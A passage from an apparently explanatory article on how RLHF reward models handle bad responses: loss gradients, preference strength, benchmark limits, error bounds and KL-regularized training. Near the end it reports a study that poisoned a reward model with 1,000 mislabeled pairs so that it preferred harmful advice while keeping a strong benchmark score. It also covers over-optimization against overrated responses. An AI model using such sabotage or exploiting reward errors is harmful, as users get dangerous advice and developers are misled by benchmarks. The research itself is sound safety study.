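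The two invented reward models for the warfarin question illustrate this. Responses A, B, C and D have quality labels of 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Both models rank them A, B, D, C, so in both the pair A and D has a weight of 0.5 and the pair C and D has a weight of 0.005. The slopes of the pairwise loss differ, because reward model 2 scores D at 1.1 and reward model 1 scores it at −2.0. With weights and slopes combined, training pushes D's score down about 12 times as hard in reward model 2, which overrates D. In reward model 1, where the only error in D's rank is that it is above C, the pair C and D supplies about a fifth of the push on D, compared with more than 90% if all pairs had equal weight.

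nDCG2 reverses these priorities. It treats a swap at the bottom exactly like one at the top and gives little weight to distant pairs, apart from what their larger gain gap restores. That would suit a developer who wants to know which of two dangerous answers is worse, though Lee and colleagues chose it for other reasons. Their lists have four members, a good and a bad response in the target language and their English equivalents, and they evaluated the models on instruction following, knowledge and reading comprehension.

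The labels also limit what *LiPO* can learn about the lowest-ranked responses. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from a small language model and had a larger reward model compare every pair. Each response's label was its average chance of winning. A response that loses every comparison therefore gets the same low label whether it is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic.

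An automated judge preferred the LambdaLoss policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for both ordinary DPO on all pairs and the Plackett-Luce version of DPO. On the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, the figures were 47.9%, 44.8% and 43.3%, in the same order. Human raters shown one summary from each method preferred the LambdaLoss one 40% of the time, against 19% and 16% for the other two. The weighting improves the typical response, but none of these tests measured how often the policy produced a very bad one, so they would not have revealed any harm from neglecting the bottom of the ranking.

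### Why order does not reveal depth

Liu and colleagues point out that training on order alone also ignores how far apart the responses are in quality. Three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same ranking as three labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the loss treats the two sets alike, even though the last response may be disastrous in the first set and is almost as good as the best in the second.

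In principle, the Bradley-Terry model recovers the size of the gap between two responses from how often annotators disagree, but it can't do this when the gap is so large that they all agree. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the gradient of the loss, which is how strongly a pair pushes the model in training, is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the correct choice.

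| Score gap in the correct direction | Strength of the push | Expected upsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 in 56 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 1 in 3,000 |

This concentrates training on pairs that the model finds hard, which is usually desirable. But once the model scores a bad response 4 units below a good one, further examples of the same kind hardly change its scores. A true gap of 4 means that annotators choose the worse response once in 56 comparisons, while a gap of 8 means they do so once in 3,000. A gap of 4 would become implausible only after about 165 comparisons in which annotators always chose the better response. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) notes that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair.

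Careless mistakes impose a lower ceiling. If annotators click the wrong button 2% of the time, they choose the better response in at most 98% of comparisons, so the fitted gap can't exceed 3.9, no matter how bad the worse response is. Whitfill and Slocum give an example close to the warfarin case. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance because annotators choose them equally often.

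Some noise in the judgements is useful. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that if annotators always pick the better option without error, in some problems no number of comparisons determines the best policy. With noise, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough for the paper's method grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. For the logistic curve, widening the largest gap from 4 to 8 multiplies that number by about 2,800. This is an upper limit for one method, and a better method might need fewer comparisons, but it shows how fast the number grows as the curve flattens.

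A language model can return different responses to the same prompt, so choosing between policies means choosing between gambles. One policy might always return the refusal, B. Another might return A 99 times in 100 and D once. If A is worth 2.0 and B is worth 1.2, the second policy is better on average if D is worth more than −78 and worse if it is worth less. Annotators would rank D last in either case, so a ranking is enough to pick the best response from a list but isn't enough to determine how much good a developer should give up to avoid a rare disaster.

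Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this for trade-offs between prompts. Two developers may be choosing between models that differ on two prompts, with model 1 better on the first and model 2 better on the second. If they agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, they supply identical comparisons. Any algorithm that uses only comparisons must then return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. The result covers every method that uses only order, including standard RLHF and DPO. Such methods may still choose well most of the time, but nothing in the data prevents a bad choice when the stakes differ between prompts.

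### Comparisons fix no point where "acceptable" begins

Comparisons determine only the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores one response to the warfarin question at −1 and one response to the limerick request at −3, the comparisons gave the model no information about which is less acceptable. Any consistency between prompts comes from how the model generalizes.

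More comparisons between bad responses would not fix this. They might show that D is worse than C, and comparisons with B, a refusal, might place both below it, but none of them would show whether B is good enough to show to anyone. Rho and Lee let their annotators reject every response, which does supply a zero point because the threshold for acceptance becomes one more item in the ranking.

The usual information formula also applies to the option to reject. Suppose an annotator sees four bad responses, each 2 units below the threshold, and can choose one or reject them all. The decision gives about 0.08 units of information about each response, even though the annotator will usually reject all four. If the responses are 8 units below, the figure drops to about 0.0003. An option to reject can therefore show that a response is unacceptable, but not how unacceptable it is. Asking annotators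 to label harm on an absolute scale addresses both problems more directly, but requires a different kind of data collection.

### Asking how strong the preference is

If order leaves out depth, a developer can ask for it. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. No money changed hands. The annotators reported that each judgement took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In training, the researchers replaced the logistic loss with the squared difference between the model's score gap and the stated amount:

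$$\text{loss} = (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2$$

Here $w$ is the stated amount. This loss does not flatten out. If $w$ is 8 and the model's gap is 4, the loss still pushes strongly to widen the gap.

In one experiment, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. The new method, which trains on the stated amounts, favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the new method favored the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. In ordinary training on the collected data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the results were weighted by the stated amounts, the new method scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%, but on purely stylistic differences the new method scored 55.6% and DPO 66.7%.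 The new method seems to have shifted training from small improvements to large ones, as intended.

It is less clear whether such payments capture rare harms. In the researchers' example of a high payment, the worse response is a useless but harmless spreadsheet error message instead of an answer about data structures. The stated amounts also had thinner tails than the Bradley-Terry model implies, so annotators rarely gave extreme values. Avoiding a response that could put someone in hospital might be worth hundreds of times as much as avoiding a clumsy sentence, but a crowdworker may never state an amount that high.

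A cheaper approach adds a margin to the usual loss. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 sort pairs into four grades, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior", and required a larger score gap for the higher grades:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

With a margin $m$ of 3, a pair whose gap is already 4 pushes the model with a strength of 0.27 instead of 0.018. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs labeled by GPT-4, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set. These gains are small, but pairwise accuracy is a poor test of this method because it measures the order of responses, while the method is meant to get the distances between them right. Qin and colleagues then propose estimating the margin from the model's own average gap in each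 batch of pairs. This saves the cost of labeling but adds no new evidence about which bad responses are worse.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a scale. The method takes a group of comparisons, such as all those made by one annotator, and sorts them from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to this list, using each comparison's score gap where the model would normally use a response's score. An extra item with a fixed value of zero goes at the end of the list, which pushes every gap to be positive, so that the preferred response scores higher. When the group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

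Ranking the comparisons by strength of preference provides a training signal where the ordinary loss has almost no gradient. If the model gives two pairs the same gap of 4 and the annotator felt more strongly about one of them, the gradient widening that pair's gap is about 0.5, compared with 0.018 under Bradley-Terry. The method needs only the order of the strengths, so it can use rough indicators such as response time. People tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data.

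Results on real data were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2. Sorting comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Sorting by the strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Sorting by response time performed poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

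Agreement between annotators worked best of the signals, but it is the least able to measure how bad a response is. All four annotators will prefer the warning about bleeding to the recommendation of a maximum daily dose, and all four may also prefer a correctly spelled sentence to a misspelled one. Agreement separates close calls from clear ones, which probably explains much of the gain, but it has the same maximum for a trivial flaw and a dangerous one. Stated strength of preference could measure more if the scale had a grade for serious harm, but MultiPref's scale ended at "clear". Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure of how well the gaps between a model's scores match the true gaps, independent of whether the model gets the order right. Calculating it exactly requires the true gaps, which real preference datasets generally do not contain.

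## Are reward models less accurate on bad responses?

In several measurements, reward models were more accurate on weak responses than on strong ones, even though preference data contains few bad responses and little information about how bad they are. But accuracy depends heavily on which response the bad one is compared with. A reward model may easily distinguish a harmful response from a decent one and still be poor at judging which of two harmful responses is worse.

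### Accuracy tends to fall as responses improve

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, measured accuracy at two levels of response quality, using rubrics instead of a reward model fitted to comparisons. For each prompt, one language model wrote a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria and another checked responses against it. A response's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. On 1,000 prompts, they tested whether the rubric and a judge model preferred the same response in a pair, treating the judge's verdict as correct. The "high-reward" pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, and the "low-reward" pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base, an earlier version not yet trained to be an assistant.

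They repeated the test after refining the rubrics. In each refinement, the rubric writer saw two responses from another model and added criteria to distinguish them. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from a wider set of strong models.

| Rubric | Agreement on high-reward pairs | Agreement on low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|
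| Initial, written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Every rubric was more accurate on the low-reward pairs, by about 20 to 26 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, and two good responses can easily meet the same criteria, so the low figures for high-reward pairs can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from random guessing. If the initial rubrics were right 70% of the time when they picked a winner, at both levels of quality, ties on 42% of the high-reward pairs and 5% of the low-reward pairs would explain the entire difference. Failing to separate two good responses is still a weakness, but a different one from preferring the worse response.

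The low-reward pairs also provide little evidence about harm. The base model's responses are worse than Qwen3-8B's, beating them on only 4–11% of prompts, but they are ordinary samples, and probably far more of them are clumsy than dangerous. The result shows that rubrics judge mediocre responses more reliably than good ones, but not how well they would judge the very worst responses.

Refinement helped most on the high-reward pairs. This was the aim, because Zhang and colleagues argue that errors about the best responses do the most damage in training. Low-reward accuracy was 1.2 points higher with one good pair than with one great pair, but over 1,000 prompts that difference could easily be chance. The content of the refinements is more suggestive. In the health domain, the weaker pairs more often led the rubric writer to add penalties and prohibitions, while the stronger pairs more often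 led it to break complex criteria into parts. Only 1.8% of all refinements added risk analysis or safety constraints.

Bai and colleagues found a similar decline with an ordinary reward model in 2022. Their final model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70% of those from the batch that used best-of-n selection, and 67% of those from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy also fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised it. They offer several reasons: sophisticated responses may be harder to judge, the dataset has fewer of them to learn from, and two very good responses tend to be close in quality.

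The last reason alone could explain the whole decline. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true score gaps between paired responses follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5, a reward model that gave every response its true score would agree with the annotators only 73% of the time, because annotators disagree about close calls. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1.0, agreement drops to 67%. So a fall from 74% to 67% doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is worse at scoring good responses than weak ones. The same caution applies to the rubrics, since a base model's responses probably vary more in quality than an assistant's.

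A reward model can be less accurate on some pairs and still be well calibrated on them. The all-knowing reward model in this example is perfectly calibrated on both sets of pairs because it gives close calls a probability near 50%. To test calibration, Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by score gap and checked how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring response. A model trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the Bradley-Terry prediction. A model trained on both helpfulness and red-team data was slightly underconfident, since annotators preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than it predicted.

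Bai and colleagues collected better responses because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, including being less well calibrated. They report no separate result for low scores. Sorting pairs by score gap can't show how reliable the models are on bad responses, because it groups a gap of 1 between two dreadful responses with a gap of 1 between two excellent ones.

A response can also score high without being good. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the reward models. The two reward models' scores agreed at first, but later in training the other reward model scored the policy's responses lower. The first reward model therefore probably overrated some of the responses it scored highest. Reward model 2 overrates warfarin response D in the same way. A study that groups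 responses by score would count that mistake as an error about good responses.

### Harmful against decent

Reward models are usually accurate when a pair contains one clearly harmful response. In an early check, Bai and colleagues used a reward model to score responses from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public set of a few thousand conversations in which people had labeled each of the AI system's turns as harmful or harmless. As a group, the harmful turns scored significantly lower, even though they were probably quite unlike the reward model's training data. Some harmful turns could still have outscored harmless ones.

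In a more recent test, described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write 799 pairs of responses to requests for advice on subjects such as medicine, law, money and home repairs. One response in each pair gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, with length and hedging matched. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model trained on 26 million comparisons, never preferred the harmful response. These pairs resemble response A against response C or D in the warfarin example, so the result is encouraging for that case.

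The standard benchmarks also suggest that this kind of comparison is easy. The safety part of *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers refusals to dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 450 safety prompts, each with one response that declines and three that comply. The reward model has to score the response that declines highest, which would happen by chance 25% of the time. The 21 leading models listed in the paper have accuracies of 88.1–96.9% on safety, compared with 61.7–89.8% on mathematics and 35.0–66.3% on following precise instructions.

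Safety is thus among the strongest areas for these models, but the test is narrow. A reward model that ranked every refusal above every attempt to comply would get all 450 prompts right. None of the prompts tests whether the model scores the worst of the three harmful responses lowest. RM-Bench, another benchmark with a safety part, also compares a chosen response with a rejected one.

Factual errors are harder to spot. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, one accurate response competes with three inaccurate ones, some of them from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. The same 21 reward models pick the accurate response 67.4–87.2% of the time. Response D contains this kind of error, and a false statement in fluent prose can do as much damage as an obviously dangerous one. A reward model's 95% on safety is therefore weak evidence of how it would score a wrong dose.

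Bai and colleagues had already seen this problem. Their reward model reached 86% on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, above a reported human average of 75%. It made three mistakes with high confidence, each time scoring a polished, misleading response higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the higher-scored response explains the Electoral College at length but states that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them, when the real figures are 538 and 270.

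Anthropic researchers had written that bad response, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues think this may be why the model was so wrong about it. The explanation fits the shortage of bad responses quite well, because a developer who samples from a well-behaved policy will seldom collect such polished misinformation. Despite high accuracy on this test and good calibration on ordinary pairs, the reward model still made a few confident errors on an unfamiliar kind of bad response.

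### Do low scores carry less detail?

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines how finely reward models grade responses at each end of the scale. The researchers had ten open reward models score every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The researchers then matched the tokens to a list of words that human experts had rated for emotional value from −5 to 5.

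Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as one would hope for an answer to that question. Scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when the prompt asked for the "best" thing instead.

When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, and the models separated negative words more finely than positive ones. Only five models showed the reversal individually. Since negative words are the fitting answers to that question, the models seem to separate answers more finely when they fit the prompt, rather than always being less sensitive to differences among unpleasant words.

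Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may become more sensitive to positive words because annotators are normally asked to choose the better response. They argue that a reward model trained to steer a policy away from harm needs enough sensitivity at the negative end. They cite an experiment in which people chose between an unremarkable holiday and one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks. People tended to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel.

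This idea is plausible, but they did not test it. An annotator who names the worse of two responses has also named the better one, so changing the question can only help if it changes what the annotator notices. Another possible explanation is that the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly flat at wide score gaps, so training does little to teach the model fine distinctions among unsuitable answers, whichever question the annotator was asked.

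One-word answers are also very different from the responses people actually receive. Most tokens make no sense as answers to this prompt, and many are code fragments. One model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while another from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments. The first model scored "pathologist" almost exactly as low as "killers". Both models put some words for minority groups near the bottom, which Christian and colleagues suspect is a side effect of training against harmful text. They report similar biases and asymmetries in longer sequences found with an optimization method.

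These results concern sensitivity, which is separate from accuracy and calibration. A reward model could score all bad answers within a narrow range and still rank them correctly. It could even be well calibrated if annotators really were undecided between them. But the slopes do show that small errors would be enough to change the order of the worst answers, because their scores are closer together.

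### Which of two bad responses is worse?

Few studies directly test whether reward models are less accurate on bad responses. In the closest one, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that reads a written safety policy along with the conversation and scores how well the last response complies. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model labels the response safe instead of unsafe. They wanted the score to reflect how severe a violation is, so that an organization could tighten or loosen its policy without training a new reward model.

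For this they needed training data about severity. They took conversations that broke a rule and had a language model divide the rule into types of violation and sort them from most to least severe. The model then wrote stricter and looser versions of the rule. For example, a loose version of a rule on violence might forbid only images of severed body parts, while a strict one would also forbid milder scenes. The researchers kept a pair only if a classifier's decisions confirmed, with high statistical confidence, that the stricter version forbade nearly everything the looser one did. They inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 had the intended order.

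The tests used two kinds of comparison. In the first, the same conversation appears under a strict and a loose version of a rule, and the model should score it as safer under the loose one. In the second, the pairs come from the existing Safe-RLHF dataset, where annotators chose the safer of two responses to a prompt.

| Model | Strict or loose rule, BeaverTails conversations | Strict or loose rule, WildGuardMix conversations | Safer of two responses, Safe-RLHF |
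|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (safety classifier) | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| ShieldGemma (safety classifier) | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| New model without severity data | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| New model with severity data | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Full new model, with varied policies as well | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

The existing models did only moderately better than chance, and LlamaGuard did hardly better than chance on the WildGuardMix conversations. Yet LlamaGuard is very good at deciding whether a response in that dataset is harmful, with an F1 score of 0.95 (1 would mean no missed harms and no false alarms). Its calibration on that yes-or-no question was also decent, with predicted probabilities off by about 5 percentage points on average. A model can evidently be accurate and fairly well calibrated about whether a response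 is harmful but still be poor at judging how harmful it is.

None of the baselines is an ordinary reward model fitted to human preferences, so the table can't show how well such models rank two harmful responses. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma were trained to classify rather than rank. The tests with strict and loose rules change the policy instead of the response, so they measure severity only indirectly. Only the Safe-RLHF column compares actual responses, and some of its pairs may contain just one harmful response.

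Adding the severity data raised accuracy in that column by 10.5 points, from 66.1% to 76.6%, although the new comparisons varied only the wording of the rules. Calibration changed less. The average error in the predicted probability that a response is safe fell from 5.6 to 4.9 percentage points on BeaverTails and from 5.7 to 3.3 on WildGuardMix. Varying the policies reduced the error on BeaverTails more, from 4.9 to 1.7 points, but hardly affected how well the model ordered responses.

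### What a good average can hide

Even the 0 errors in 799 pairs that Puri and Prakash found leave room for rare failures. Suppose a reward model gets a fraction $p$ of such pairs wrong. The chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

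With any larger error rate, the chance of at least one mistake would have been more than 95%. The table applies this calculation to tests of several sizes. The RewardBench figure comes from *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which counts 2,984 cases across all subjects.

| Trials without an error | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 450 (the safety part of RewardBench 2) | 1 in 150 |
| 799 (the pairs of Puri and Prakash) | 1 in 270 |
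| 2,984 (all of RewardBench) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To show that a reward model errs less than once in 10,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 30,000 trials with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. The labels must also be nearly perfect. If 1 label in 200 is wrong, a flawless reward model would appear to make about 150 mistakes in 30,000 trials, and a flawed model's real mistakes would be hard to distinguish from labeling errors.

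The bound also assumes that the test pairs are independent draws from the comparisons the reward model will make in use, but real errors cluster. Puri and Prakash ran a second test with 100 pairs for each of eight open-ended questions, and the same reward model preferred the harmful response in 4 of the 800 pairs (0.5%). All four errors were on a question about being granted one wish, so the error rate was 4% on that question and zero on the other seven.

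Calibration is even harder to check at the extremes. In the 799 advice pairs, the sound response scored about 37 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that size gives the harmful response less than one chance in a quadrillion of being preferred. The test supports the order, but it can only show that this probability is probably below 1 in 270, so the true probability could be a trillion times higher than predicted and the results would look the same.

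Averages across subjects obscure much more. The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of six parts, so an 11-point drop on safety lowers it by less than 2 points. Failing on 1% of the safety prompts lowers it by 0.17 points. Scores can also vary within the safety category. *RewardBench* divides its safety prompts into subsets, and the reward model in *ARES* (2026) scored 78.7% on one of them before its developers repaired it with extra safety data, and 94.8% afterward.

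Puri and Prakash then showed that a reward model can learn to prefer harmful advice while keeping its leaderboard rank. They fine-tuned the Skywork model on 1,000 pairs from a single field, with the harmful advice labeled as the chosen response. The model preferred the harmful response in 88% of the 799 test pairs after training on medical pairs, and in 98% after training on financial pairs. The preference spread to every field they tested, including home safety and law.

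On RewardBench 2, the medically trained version fell from 83.8% to 78.5% overall and from 96.3% to 85.3% on safety. It still beat another leading reward model, untampered, which scored 77.9% overall, so a developer choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the sabotaged one. The sabotaged model probably still scored well because the benchmark's safety prompts test whether a model favors declining a dangerous request, while the sabotage concerned the quality of advice on ordinary questions.

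Pairwise accuracy also treats every misranking as equally harmful, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a measure that takes the size of an error into account. They trained reward models on annotators' grades of preference strength, and on held-out data the predicted grade was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time. This figure is also an average, so it could be high even if the models made a few large errors about harmful responses.

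### Does the shortage of bad responses cause the errors?

A direct test would be to train reward models on datasets that differ only in their share of bad responses. No published experiment appears to have done this. Several come close, but each also changes something else.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-team data. Models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained mostly on helpfulness comparisons tended to prefer the more harmful response. Unbalanced mixtures hurt the accuracy of larger models much less. This is strong evidence that a reward model needs some relevant comparisons, but the two kinds of data differ in their prompts and the question annotators were asked, as well as in how many bad responses they contain.

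Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference data and on both combined. The Skywork data helped most with safety, the Tulu data helped most with factual accuracy, and the combination had the best average. The collections differ in too many ways to attribute these results to any single cause.

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. They added mathematics comparisons to its training first, then code, then safety. The model started with 71.9% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with about 87% on mathematics and on code. Its safety accuracy fell to 68.9% after the mathematics comparisons and to 68.0% after the code comparisons, then rose to 82.2% after the safety comparisons.

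Comparisons in mathematics and code normally include wrong answers, so these datasets contained bad responses, but not the kind relevant to safety. Although pairs of good and broken code give a reward model many examples of failures, in this experiment training on such examples didn't improve judgements about safety and seems to have made them slightly worse.

The most telling evidence comes from a control condition in Puri and Prakash's study. To test whether the harmful labels or fine-tuning itself had caused the collapse, they trained another copy of the Skywork model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses gave sound advice and the politer one was marked as chosen.

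After training on a thousand comparisons between good responses, this copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the 799 test pairs, up from zero, and in 22% of the medical pairs. The average gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. On the eight open-ended questions, however, the copy preferred the harmful response in 0.1% of pairs, compared with 0.5% before.

This is an extreme version of the usual shortage. The copy learned a single new preference from a narrow set of pairs at the end of its training, while a normal dataset mixes many subjects and contains at least some bad responses. Some of the harmful advice may also have been more polite than the sound advice, in which case the copy was doing what it had been trained to do. Training another copy with a few of the politeness pairs replaced by comparisons between sound and harmful advice would have shown how many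 bad responses it takes to prevent the damage.

A full experiment would keep the prompts, the annotators and the total number of comparisons the same, and raise the share of pairs containing a bad response from, say, 0.1% to 1% and then to 10%. It would measure accuracy and calibration separately for pairs of good responses, pairs of bad responses, and mixed pairs. Accuracy is already so high on mixed pairs where the bad response is obviously bad that extra data could hardly improve it. If the shortage of bad responses matters, accuracy should improve on pairs of bad responses and on mixed pairs where the bad response looks good. Accuracy on pairs of good responses would probably fall somewhat, because each added pair containing a bad response would replace a pair of good ones.

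## Do errors about bad responses harm a model trained to maximize reward?

Ranking bad responses in the wrong order hardly affects the average quality of a model trained to maximize reward, because training makes all of those responses rare. But if a bad response is overrated, training makes it more common, which can do significant damage. Most of the evidence for neglecting the worst responses concerns ranking them in the wrong order, and nearly all of it measures average quality.

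### Why errors at the top cost more

Zhang and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. They score each response's true quality from 0 to 1 and assume the reference model's responses are spread evenly over that range. A response of quality 0.9 is then better than 90% of what the reference model writes. A policy's average quality equals its win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats one from the reference model.

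A response of quality $q$ gets the score $f(q)$ from the reward model. The function $f$ may shuffle the scale in any way that leaves the scores evenly spread from 0 to 1. After training, the share of responses with a score near $u$ is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so

$$\text{average quality} = \int_0^1 g(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $g(u)$ is the true quality of a response with score $u$, and the denominator of $w(u)$ makes the weights sum to one. Shuffling never changes the spread of scores, so every reward model moves the policy equally far from the reference model for a given $\beta$. Any difference in average quality therefore comes from the reward model's errors.

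With $\beta$ at 0.1, about 2.7 times as much of the trained policy's output comes from each tenth of the score scale as from the tenth below it. The top tenth accounts for 63% of the output and the bottom tenth for less than 0.01%. Reversing the order of responses within the top tenth lowers the win rate by about one percentage point, which is about 8,100 times the effect of doing the same in the bottom tenth.

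Zhang and colleagues simulated reward models that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses and rank the rest correctly. The table shows the results of their formula when half the scale is reversed.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Win rate, correct ranking | Win rate, worst half reversed | Win rate, best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 65.7% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 63.1% |
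| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 52.0% |

When the best half is reversed, the policy improves at first and then gets worse as training continues, a pattern developers call over-optimization. When the worst half is reversed, the damage is small at first and disappears with more training. Light training gives less protection against these errors because the policy still produces some of the worst responses. With $\beta$ at 0.5, 3.5% of its output comes from the bottom tenth.

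In the simulations, if the reward model orders the top 40% of responses correctly, the win rate is close to the best possible however it orders the rest. By the formula, completely reversing the lower 60% reduces the win rate by less than one point when $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordering only the top 10% correctly also achieves a win rate close to the best possible, but only once the policy has moved further from the reference model.

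Reinforcement learning experiments support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on scores from their rubrics and compared its responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished assistant. The rubric refined on one pair of great responses was more accurate on strong responses than the one refined on a pair of good responses, and slightly less accurate on weak ones. It still produced the better policy, with win rates of 26.5% on health questions and 42.2% on finance questions, compared with 22.4% and 39.1% for the other rubric. In longer training runs in these two fields, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with several diverse great responses kept their gains much longer.

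These results support the theory, though the same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the final responses. The rubrics that worked best were also the most accurate on weak responses, so their success can't be attributed to accuracy on strong responses alone.

### Does it matter which response a developer rejects?

DPO trains the policy on pairs directly, so one can ask how much the quality of each member of a pair matters. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that DPO reaches if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions:

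$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains probability if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues argue that two very different sets of rejected responses can lead to much the same policy if they differ only where chosen responses are rare, because the ratio of chosen to rejected responses is small there with either set.

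To test this, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A separate reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automated judge compares the model's answers to 805 general questions with those of a reference model. On 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, they always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one. As the chosen response went from second worst to best, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

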